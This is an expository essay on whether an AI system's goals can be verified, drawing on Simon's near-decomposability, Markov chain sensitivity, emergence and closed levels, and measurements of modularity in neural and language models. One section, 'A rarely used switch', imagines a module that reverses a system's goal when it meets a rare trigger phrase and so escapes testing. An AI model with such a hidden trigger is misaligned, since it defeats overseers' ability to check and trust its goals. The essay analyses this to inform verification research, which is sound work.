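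Simon did not take the number seriously as an estimate for evolution, and either figure supports his point that complex systems form much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. The complex systems that have had time to form should therefore mostly be hierarchies.

The watchmaker argument supports hierarchy rather than near-decomposability. Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* describes Simon's paper as interweaving these two notions with complexity and modularity, but a system can be hierarchical without being nearly decomposable. Hora assembles his watch unit by unit, but once it is running, a jam in one wheel can stop all the others. Simon introduced near-decomposability as a good approximation for at least some kinds of hierarchy, but by the end of the paper he attributed it to hierarchies in general, which the watchmaker argument does not justify.

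Training a neural network is also unlike making a watch. The network is complete from the start, though bad at its task, and training adjusts its weights a little at a time. Interrupting the training leaves the weights as they are. Without Tempus's penalty for interruptions, Hora's design has no advantage.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. The clicks help this much because a dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials. A training algorithm instead calculates which way to adjust every weight given the current values of all the others. This can work even when the best value of each weight depends on thousands of other weights. Successful training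 is therefore little reason to expect modules.

Developers work in stages when they train a finished model further, and the finished model is a kind of stable intermediate form. But further training usually changes the model's existing weights, whereas Hora's units go into the watch unaltered. Something else about training could still produce modules, so finding out whether trained networks have them requires looking inside the networks.

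Even in evolution, near-decomposability depends on the mechanism. Shpak and colleagues asked when the conditions of the Simon-Ando theorem hold in models of a population moving between genotypes. The conditions hold, at least trivially, for quite a wide range of cases when single mutations occur at a low enough rate, but they appear hard to satisfy when parents' genes recombine.

### Simon's qualifications

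Simon wrote that, of all conceivable systems, nearly decomposable matrices describe "vanishingly few systems", and fewer still as ε gets smaller. But he thought such systems were common in nature. For example, the bonds between atoms in a molecule typically have an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another have about 10. If ε is just below the strength of the bonds inside molecules, the blocks of the matrix are the molecules.

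In Simon's main economic example, the price of a good depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few other goods and on some overall averages, so the economy is nearly decomposable in most respects. But consumption has strong links to most other sectors, so Simon had to treat it separately. A network in which almost every component read from and wrote to one shared store of information would need a similar exception for that store. If the network's motivations ran through the store, the exception would cover what people wanted to verify.

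Simon also noticed that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. In systems with such connections, one has to find the blocks by measuring which parts affect which, rather than by looking at which parts are close together.

Simon's most worrying remark is that complex systems that are not hierarchical may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they overlook everything that isn't. Computers have increased how much we can store and calculate since 1962, but that helps only a little if the work grows exponentially with the number of parts, as in Dijkstra's count of routes through a program.

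### A rarely used switch

Suppose an AI system has two modules. One chooses actions that serve a goal. The other scans incoming text for a phrase that occurs in one input in a million, and reverses the goal when it finds the phrase. On every other input, no signal passes between the modules. Averaged over all inputs, the interaction is tiny, but it determines whether the system keeps its goal.

Interactions between modules can have large consequences even when they are weak on average. In *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, Watson and Pollack argue that modules need not be approximately independent, because modules with few connections between them can still depend strongly on one another, and the interactions between them may then be critically important.

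The switch is not a counterexample to the Simon-Ando theorem, because the theorem as it stands doesn't cover it. Shpak and colleagues note that the theorem's criteria hold only for linear systems, in which doubling a signal doubles its effect. Heat flow is linear, so if little heat gets through a wall per degree of difference, the next room can warm up only slowly. The phrase detector is nonlinear, because it has no effect until the phrase appears and then has its full effect.

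The theorem applies to the switch if we treat the system as a Markov chain with two blocks of states, one in which it pursues its original goal and one in which it pursues the reverse. The probability of crossing from the first block to the second is one in a million per input. However, the theorem establishes independence only for the short run. An agent that reads one input per second reads a million in less than 12 days, and by then there is a 63% chance that it has met the phrase at least once. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* describes such chains as having long periods of fairly constant behaviour interrupted by "sudden, extreme changes". An observer who watched only during a quiet period would think the goal was stable.

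The weak links almost entirely determine the system's long-run behaviour. If the system switches to the reversed goal with probability a per input and switches back with probability b, it spends a share a/(a + b) of its time pursuing the reversed goal. When both probabilities are one in a million, the share is 50%. Raising a to three in a million raises the share to 75%, although no entry in the matrix changes by more than two millionths. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, concluded that the long-run behaviour of such chains is quite sensitive to small changes in their probabilities.

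That conclusion depends on what counts as small. If a rises by 1% of its own value, the share rises only from 50% to about 50.2%. *Blockwise Perturbation Theory for Markov Chains* (1998) shows that nearly uncoupled chains are generally insensitive to changes that are small in proportion to each block of the matrix. Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, likewise found that the problem is usually well-conditioned if the analysis respects the block structure, so small errors in the data lead to small errors in the answer. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, found that many chains are extremely sensitive to changes in some entries of the matrix and insensitive to changes in others, and derived bounds that identify the sensitive entries.

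Predicting long-run behavior therefore requires estimating the weak links with small relative error, and these are the hardest links to measure by watching the system. For example, estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences, or about 100 million inputs.

A nonlinear system may not have one fixed set of modules. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha developed a method for finding modules that can vary with the system's state, the timescale and the kind of disturbance. They found modules even in simulated systems where all the couplings were alike, and these modules depended on the initial state and on how the system was disturbed. A network might similarly be nearly decomposable on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones.

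One could repair the definition by making ε an upper limit, rather than an average, on how much one module can affect another in any situation the system might meet. By that standard the phrase detector has a strong link to the goal, so the system is not nearly decomposable. But recording signals in a sample of runs cannot establish such a limit. Establishing it requires a proof, which is itself a verification problem, though possibly an easier one if only a few signals can pass between the modules.

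## Emergence and self-contained higher levels

People often call a goal emergent if it belongs to a whole system and to none of its parts. The 20-degree resting temperature of the room with the heater and the cooler is emergent in this sense. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines the word by this kind of novelty and adds that nobody has established whether emergent properties must also be unpredictable or irreducible. The resting temperature is neither unpredictable nor irreducible, since it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. The argument against verification therefore requires a stronger sense of emergence.

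### Strong and weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes two such senses. He calls a property strongly emergent if it gives the whole a causal power over its parts that does not come from the activity of those parts. He grants that this is logically possible, but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving research programme that uses it.

Nothing about neural networks suggests that an AI's goals are strongly emergent. If they were, someone who knew every weight and every input could still be wrong about what the AI would do. But a computer calculates each output from the weights, the input and sometimes random numbers, and anyone with the same numbers can repeat the calculation.

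A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, spreads out and keeps changing. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that a being with unlimited calculating speed would get the answer sooner, but would still have to simulate the pattern.

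Simon took a similar position in 1962, writing that someone facing a complex system can be both an "in-principle reductionist" and a pragmatic holist. Such a person accepts that the parts and the laws of their interaction determine the properties of the whole, but studies the whole in its own terms because those properties are hard to infer from the parts.

The argument against verification requires only weak emergence, because its conclusion is that proofs about goals are intractable, meaning that they would take too much computation. If input length is limited, a language model has a finite number of possible inputs, so the obstacle to simulating them all is the amount of computation required, which is far more than anyone could carry out.

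Even the amount of computation needed depends on the property being checked. In Life, a dead cell with no living neighbours stays dead, so a pattern can extend by at most one cell per step in each direction. This limits the size of any pattern after any number of steps, including the R pentomino after 1,103 steps, without any simulation. Similarly, finding out which shares an agent will buy might require a simulation, while a short proof could show that it will never buy shares in a coal company.

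### Properties of an infinite lattice

Some physicists think that certain properties of a whole cannot be derived from its parts even in principle. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proved a result of this kind about the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. The lattice is a grid of spins, each 0 or 1, and its energy depends on neighbouring spins. The result concerns the magnetisation of the ground state, which is the proportion of spins that are 1 when the lattice has its lowest energy.

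In their proof, Gu and colleagues design small blocks of spins whose energy is lowest when the spins on one edge are a chosen function of the spins on the opposite edge. When these blocks tile the plane, each row computes the next step of a cellular automaton, a system like Life in which every cell follows the same local rule. A magnetic field along the lattice's edge sets the starting pattern. The ground state of an infinite lattice therefore records every step of a computation that goes on forever.

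Some cellular automata can run any computer program. Gu and colleagues encode such automata in a lattice of spins and add larger blocks that are all 1s or all 0s depending on the cell they copy, so that the program's outcome affects the lattice's magnetisation. A general method for calculating the magnetisation could then be used to determine whether any given program ever halts, which no method can do. The same is true of many other large-scale properties of the lattice. There are therefore particular lattices for which nobody can prove the correct value of such a property. Each spin in these lattices interacts with only four others, so having few links does not make a system easy to analyse.

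The interactions between the spins still determine the magnetisation, so this is not strong emergence. The result leaves open whether someone can calculate the magnetisation of a particular lattice, and Gu and colleagues note that many periodic lattices are soluble.

The undecidability comes from the infinite size. A finite lattice of N spins has 2^N arrangements, so in principle one could calculate the energy of each and pick the lowest. Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that scientists understand real, finite systems through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only in the infinite limit. That is a good reason to study infinite lattices, but someone verifying a network with fixed memory does not need these concepts if they can get the answer another way.

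For finite lattices, the difficulty is again the amount of computation required. A follow-up paper, *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012), connects these emergent properties with NP-complete properties of finite lattices. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The infinite case matters for AI only if an agent can run forever and keep adding memory.

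### Levels that predict themselves

Since simulating every case is impractical, a verifier needs a simpler description of the system. Such descriptions exist for computer programs. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider a computer that carries out the command c = a + b. A programmer can predict c from a and b without tracking details such as the spin of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues ask when other systems have a level that is self-contained in this way, and distinguish informational, causal and computational closure.

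One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. The full description specifies which chamber each molecule is in, and the coarse description gives only the number in the left chamber. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability one half. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, that number falls by one with probability 0.375 and rises by one with probability 0.125, regardless of which 30 they are.

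A coarse description forms a closed level if it is informationally closed, meaning that its own history predicts its future as well as the full detail would. The count of molecules meets this condition, and so do the blocks of the symmetric four-state chain, even when the links between blocks are strong.

To check whether the count is causally closed, we sort all the detailed histories of the gas into classes, putting two histories together if they give the same probabilities for future counts. We then sort the histories of the count alone by the same rule. The count is causally closed if the two sets of classes correspond one to one. In that case, setting the present count controls future counts as well as possible, and choosing which molecules to move gives no further control. This conclusion about control assumes that the full description leaves out nothing relevant.

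Computational closure is defined by comparing two machines. We build the first by grouping detailed histories that give the same prediction about the full detailed future, and treating each group as a state of a machine that generates the system's behaviour. We build the second in the same way for the coarse description, using only coarse histories. The coarse description is computationally closed if merging states of the detailed machine yields the coarse machine, which means the coarse level carries out part of the whole system's computation.

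Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure always coincide. Either one implies computational closure, provided that the coarse description depends only on the system's present state. A four-state chain is a counterexample to the converse. From state 1 or 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2, and from state 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The coarse description labels states 1 and 2 "A" and states 3 and 4 "B". If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of letters is statistically the same as tosses of a fair coin. A one-state machine can model a fair coin, and merging all the states of any machine produces a one-state machine, so the letters are computationally closed. But they are not informationally closed, because someone who knows the exact state can predict the next letter with certainty: A follows 1 and 3, and B follows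 2 and 4.

If B stood for abandoning a goal, a verifier who studied only the letters would think this happened by chance, when the system's exact state determines it. Verification therefore needs informational closure.

### Closed levels without weak links

Some systems have a closed level even though all their parts interact strongly. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a ring of cells, each 0 or 1, that follows rule 150. A cell's next value is 1 if the sum of its value and its two neighbours' is odd, and 0 otherwise. Changing one cell changes three cells at the next step, so no cell is even nearly independent of its neighbours.

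However, whether the number of 1s in the ring is odd or even never changes. Each cell's value enters into three of the new values, and tripling a number does not change whether it is odd or even. This proof covers rings of any size, every starting pattern and any length of time. No part of the ring determines this property, since someone who knew every cell except one could not tell whether the total was odd or even.

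Another example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which every neuron can affect every other. A formula sets its weights so that the network tends to return to stored patterns. Rosas and colleagues show that the probabilities of its next state depend only on how closely its present activity resembles each stored pattern.

Suppose a Hopfield network has 100 neurons and one stored pattern. Let m be the share of neurons that match the pattern minus the share that do not. At a moderate level of noise, each neuron matches at the next step with probability (1 + tanh 2m)/2, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If 60 neurons match now, about 69 will match at the next step on average. Repeating the calculation from each average gives roughly 82, 93, 97 and 98. The network has about 10^30 possible states, but the number of matching neurons has only 101 possible values,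 and its current value alone determines the exact probability of each next value. A table with 101 rows is therefore enough to calculate how reliably the network returns to its pattern.

These proofs, like the one about the symmetric four-state chain, do not combine results about separate parts. So even if proofs about parts combine only when the parts interact weakly, that does not rule out a proof at a closed level. If someone could state a goal property at such a level of an AI system, they could check it there.

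Describing a system differently can also produce weak links. McKenzie describes systems in which new entities form at an intermediate scale and interact only weakly with one another. A simple mathematical analogy is a pair of numbers, x and y, that become 0.5x + 0.4y and 0.4x + 0.5y at each step. Each number depends heavily on the other. But their sum is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and their difference by 0.1, so the sum and the difference don't affect each other. Someone who looked for modules only among individual neurons could similarly miss modules made of combinations of neurons.

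### Finding a closed level and trusting it

Closed levels are hard to find. There are soon too many candidates to try them all, as with the groupings of a Markov chain, and Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule". People found the closed levels of the ring and the Hopfield network because both systems are so regular. All the cells in the ring follow one rule, and a short formula gives all the Hopfield network's weights. A trained network is less regular, because training adjusts every weight individually. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the machines their theory requires are difficult to build from data for large systems.

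A closed level can also be useless. Labelling every state "1" gives a closed level, because the next label is always "1". To be useful to a verifier, a level has to distinguish states in which the system pursues its goal from states in which it doesn't.

A level that seems closed may not stay closed on unfamiliar inputs. Rosas and colleagues assume that a system's statistics do not change over time, and their test for closure uses an average amount of information, so rare events contribute little. Suppose the coarse description of the system with the one-in-a-million phrase detector records only which goal the system is pursuing. A predictor that ignores the text loses only about 0.00002 bits of information per input, so this level looks almost perfectly closed, even though the text determines when the goal reverses.

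A verifier should therefore require all the detailed states in a group, including those that never occurred in testing, to give the same probabilities for the coarse future. The proof about the ring meets this standard. For a trained network, someone would have to prove this from the weights, and prove it again after any further training.

No one has yet shown that a large AI model has a closed level at which its goals can be stated. Rosas and colleagues found a closed level in a neural network, but it was a Hopfield network, whose weights follow a known formula.

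### The dispute over language models

Many researchers say that large language models show emergence, but most of them mean that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger or train on more data, not that the models have a self-contained higher level. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use the word this way. For example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

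Some of these jumps may come from how people score the answers. If a correct answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently, those three scores correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, a much steadier rise. Krakauer and colleagues report that a follow-up study found smooth improvement in some abilities when it used more gradual measures, though others question how general this is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a debate about how models get from memorising to generalising, and about whether anyone can predict new abilities from their causes.

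Krakauer and colleagues require an emergent model to contain coarse-grained variables that explain or predict its behaviour without the details of weights and activations. Surprise and abruptness are not enough, since a program might start working only once someone adds its final loop, and nobody would call that emergence. Their requirement is close to requiring a closed level, so their assessment of the evidence bears on verification.

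Krakauer and colleagues contrast two ways a system can come to have coarse-grained variables. In a gas, these variables arise from many nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. A language model instead absorbs complicated structure from its training data, and training adjusts each of its parts separately. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that researchers have to look inside a language model to show that it has a simpler level. Good performance is not enough, because in the extreme case a model could fit every detail of its data without forming any coarse-grained model of it.

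Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible example of emergence. Researchers trained this network only on sequences of legal moves in Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to make predictions. They also quote researchers at Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that a faithful description of their model's mechanisms apparently required "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If that remains true with better methods, any closed level that exists may be too complicated to help a verifier.

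Krakauer and colleagues use folk psychology as an example of a successful higher-level theory. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and it often predicts behaviour without any neuroscience. Describing an AI by its goals is much the same practice, but the description could support a proof only if it also held in unusual cases.

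## Measuring how modular a neural network is

The last premise of the argument against verification is that a trained network's motivations are not carried by any part that interacts only weakly with the rest of the network. Testing this premise requires finding the network's parts and measuring how strongly they interact. Researchers have devised several measures of modularity, and a network can look modular by one but not by another.

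### Counting connections

One approach treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is a line. A line's strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight. For example, six neurons could form two triangles joined by a single line, with all seven lines having a strength of 1.

Newman's Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman, compares the strength of the lines within groups with what chance would produce. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a paper on how language models process rare words, writes it as

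Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the line between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of the lines at neuron i, and m is the total for the whole graph. The last factor, δ, is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected strength between the two neurons if the lines were redrawn at random but each neuron kept its total. In the example, 6/7 of the strength lies within the triangles, compared with 1/2 on average after random redrawing, so Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one group would give a Q of 0. To score a network, a program searches for the grouping with the highest Q.

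The normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines from group Xᵢ to all other groups, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of kⱼ over the neurons in Xᵢ. Each triangle has one line leading out and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is 2/7. Dividing by the number of groups, 2, gives the average share of a group's volume that leaves the group, 1/7 or 14%.

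Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut would take far too long in a large network, so programs approximate it by spectral clustering. This method treats the network as a Markov chain, in which a walker moves at random from neuron to neuron, choosing each line with probability proportional to its strength. If the network has modules, the walker rarely leaves one, just as heat rarely crosses a thick wall in Simon's example. The chain's slowest-changing patterns then have almost the same value throughout each module. The program calculates the slowest few patterns, uses each neuron's values in them as its coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

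Both measures ignore the inputs a network receives, and in their usual form they also ignore the signs of the weights, so they miss signals that cancel out. An experiment in *Neural Sculpting* shows how much this can matter. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on a task with two independent halves, where the first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. They measured the strength of each path from an input to an output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along it. In networks with one layer between input and output, paths within a half were significantly stronger than paths that crossed between halves. With two or three layers in between, they found no such difference.

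Yet all these networks solved the task perfectly, so the signals on the paths between the halves must have cancelled out or been too weak to change an answer. The halves separated only after Patil and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained the network, a procedure called pruning. A graph can therefore show strong links between parts that hardly affect each other's results.

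### Trained networks and shuffled copies

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured the n-cuts of many image classifiers, each divided into twelve groups. Any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones is fairly easy to divide, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence of modularity. They therefore made 50 copies of each network, or 100 for the largest ones, and shuffled the weights within each layer of every copy. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

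The table gives some of the n-cuts divided by twelve, which is the average share of connection strength that leaves a group. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives signals from the whole previous layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

| Network | Images | Trained | Shuffled copies |
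|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Fully connected, pruned | Handwritten digits | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Fully connected, dropout, pruned | Handwritten digits | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, pruned | Handwritten digits | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16 | Photographs (ImageNet) | 65.0% | 68.4% |
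| ResNet-50 | Photographs (ImageNet) | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | Photographs (ImageNet) | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every fully connected network in the first three rows divided more cleanly than all 50 of its copies. Each of the six ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested divided more cleanly than at least 99 of its 100 copies. The small convolutional networks usually did no better than their copies, and after pruning most did worse. Inception-V3 has the lowest score in the table, but its copies score almost as low, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from its human-designed architecture rather than from what it learned.

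For verification, the size of these shares matters more than the comparison with chance. In the fully connected networks that were more modular than their shuffled copies by the widest margin, about 70% of the connection strength ran between groups, whereas Simon's definition requires the links between blocks to be weak. Dividing such a network into two groups instead of twelve cuts the share to about 17%, but the share is then just as low in the shuffled copies. By this measure, a network can be reliably more modular than chance and still be far from nearly decomposable.

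Filan and colleagues also checked whether training produces clusters automatically. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels. They became no more clusterable until they were pruned, and then they only matched their shuffled copies. With 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning the labels, even when the labels are random.

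Researchers can encourage clusters to form. Before training some fully connected networks, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, then multiplied the weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6. After normal training and pruning, 48% of the connection strength left its group instead of 74%, and accuracy on new digits was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. They also tried penalising networks during training for being hard to divide. In small pruned networks, this lowered the share from 59% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Neither method made their convolutional networks clusterable.

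### Testing what the groups do

A cluster of connections might have no function of its own. A follow-up paper, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), compared clusters with random groups of neurons. It measured how much a network's performance dropped without each group and how consistently the group's neurons responded to the same features of an image. Some but not all clusters were important and coherent.

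Another option is to group neurons by how they behave. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q once from a network's weights, for structural modularity, and once from the correlations between its neurons' activity, for functional modularity. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared eight measures of how similar two neurons are, using 249 small networks that recognised digits. Four of the measures were based on how neurons respond to inputs (upstream), and four on how they affect the output (downstream).

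The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Neurons that detect similar things can have different effects. Someone looking for a goal would presumably care more about effects, so researchers who identify modules by recording what neurons respond to could find the wrong ones.

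Dropout raised Q more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Their explanation is that a network in which neurons keep disappearing learns near-copies of them, which form a tight cluster. They note that such a cluster has little to do with what people normally mean by a module. The same copying may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable.

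Neuroscientists have a stricter standard, double dissociation. They look for one part whose removal harms only function A and another whose removal harms only function B. Removing or zeroing part of a network for this purpose is called ablation. A double dissociation index turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

DDI = max(min(a₁, a₂) − max(b₁, b₂), 0).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the drops in accuracy that the two ablations are meant to cause, and b₁ and b₂ are the unintended drops they cause in the other function. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones are 10 and 5, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

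A double dissociation shows that each part is necessary for one function and not the other, but the parts may still interact strongly, exchanging signals constantly on tasks that need both. Ablation can also miss a part that has a backup, because removing either copy changes nothing. And the result applies only to the inputs tested. For example, ablating the detector for a one-in-a-million phrase, described in the discussion of weak links, would almost certainly make no difference in a test of ordinary inputs. A measure that uses the weights would include the detector's connections, but wouldn't show that they can reverse the system's goal.

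### Changing the coordinates

All these scores depend on what one takes to be the parts. The pair of numbers x and y from the discussion of closed levels has the update matrix

[[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]].

The n-cut can change even when only the description of the system does. If x and y are the two groups, and each number's effect on itself counts as strength within its group, the n-cut is 0.4/0.9 + 0.4/0.9 = 0.89. This is close to 1, the value it would have if each number depended equally on itself and the other, so the system looks strongly coupled when described by x and y. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces x and y with their sum and difference, apart from a constant factor. These don't affect each other, so the n-cut falls to 0.

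A change of coordinates can split any linear system with symmetric links into independent pieces, however strong the links are, because some rotation turns any symmetric matrix into one with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Neural networks don't split so easily, because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose a network replaces negative numbers with zero before it applies the matrix above. The pairs (1, −1) and (0, 0) both have a sum of 0, but after one step their sums are 0.9 and 0, so the current sum no longer determines the next one. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a change of coordinates reveals modules in a real network.

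Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran such experiments. They define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before:

1. At the unit level, two functions use separate sets of neurons.
2. At the orthogonal level, the functions use separate subspaces after a rotation of the network's activations. A subspace is a set of directions, which may run across many neurons.
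3. At the linear level, the map that separates the functions may also stretch and slant the axes, as long as one can undo it and the stretching is not too uneven.

Their main test used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step. Each had 256 neurons and had learned eleven simple tasks. In one task the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it reports the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks have no computation in common. For each level, Saha and colleagues trained a map to find a subspace for each task, zeroed that subspace at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. The networks came in two versions, which differ in the function that each neuron applies. Tanh levels off for large inputs in both directions, and softplus only for negative ones. The double dissociation indices were:

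| Function | By neuron | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks had no modules, because most of their neurons take part in both tasks. Even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks reached a score of only 0.08. But in rotated coordinates, the tasks are partly separate. In the softplus row, the score for general linear maps is lower than the score for rotations. A general linear map can do anything a rotation can, so the search must have missed the best map. A low score is therefore weak evidence that no separating map exists.

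A flexible enough map might show modules that don't exist, so Saha and colleagues ran controls. They trained ten more networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the axes equally unevenly and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the eleven-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above about 0.05, whichever map the researchers used. The maps seem to show a separation only where the functions are separate.

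These ten networks also show that a network can represent a variable along one direction but depend on others to do the task. Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of its variation, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace, chosen because it was sufficient for the task, lowered accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on colour.

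Saha and colleagues tested their vision and language models by retrieval, without ablating anything in this way. They looked up each image's nearest neighbours within each subspace and counted how many shared its content or artistic style. In one vision model, searching the style subspace returned 1.1 times as many style matches as searching the content subspace when the map could only reorder neurons, 7.2 times as many after a rotation and 16.1 times as many after a general linear map. In language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, grammar and meaning also separated much better after a rotation or a general linear map. These results show that the models represent these things separately but, as with the motion direction, not that they use them separately. Saha and colleagues list testing behaviour as a next step.

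A search among single neurons can therefore miss modules, but a score of 0.47 is far from near-decomposability. General linear maps also make proofs harder. Some of the maps for a vision model stretched certain directions roughly 10,000 times as much as others, so a leak between subspaces that looks negligible in the new coordinates could be large in the network's original coordinates.

### Modules in language models

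*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest ablation results for language models. For each of 46 tasks in six models, the experimenters removed the neurons that the task relied on and measured the effect on the other 45. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Removing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in the other domains by less than 0.5%. These figures are the best case, because language was the most selective domain. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. Models without their physical reasoning neurons wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

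The evidence for modularity is less clear for larger components. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked components of three models from the Llama family to the skills they support, then grouped the components, and separately the skills, into communities with strong ties. Each community of components had its own mix of skills, but the communities of skills did not match familiar categories such as memory or social cognition. If the communities of components were modules in a strong sense, training only the relevant one should improve a skill efficiently. Doing so changed the weights more than other kinds of training did, but accuracy was not clearly better than after training an equal number of random components, and training all the components worked best.

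The two results are compatible because the first concerns individual neurons and the second concerns components that each contain many neurons. A component could easily include neurons from several modules.

Other studies group neurons without testing what each group does. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into between 5 and 20 groups, according to which texts activate them together. They could label the groups with recognisable topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing, and with 20 groups the programming one split into narrower specialities. But their method puts every neuron into exactly one group, so the separation is partly an assumption, and they did not ablate the groups.

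*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that every layer of every model it examined had between 6 and 87 communities of units with correlated activity. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a new architecture for language models, reports that a graph of the weights develops a positive Q during training. A positive Q means only that there are more links within groups than expected by chance, so neither finding implies that the links between groups are weak.

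### Why networks become modular

Biologists have proposed that modules evolve because the environment keeps changing in modular ways. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported evolving tiny simulated networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel grid. When the goal was always to detect a pattern on both sides, the networks that evolved were not modular. When the goal alternated between "both sides" and "either side", the networks evolved one module for each side, so only a small final part had to change at each switch.

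That explanation has had a mixed record. In *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts on what selects for modularity, CallumMcDougall (2022) describes trying to repeat the experiment with two collaborators, with some simplifications. Their networks did not become modular under either regime. They suspected that alternating between the same two goals can favour networks fine-tuned for that one switch.

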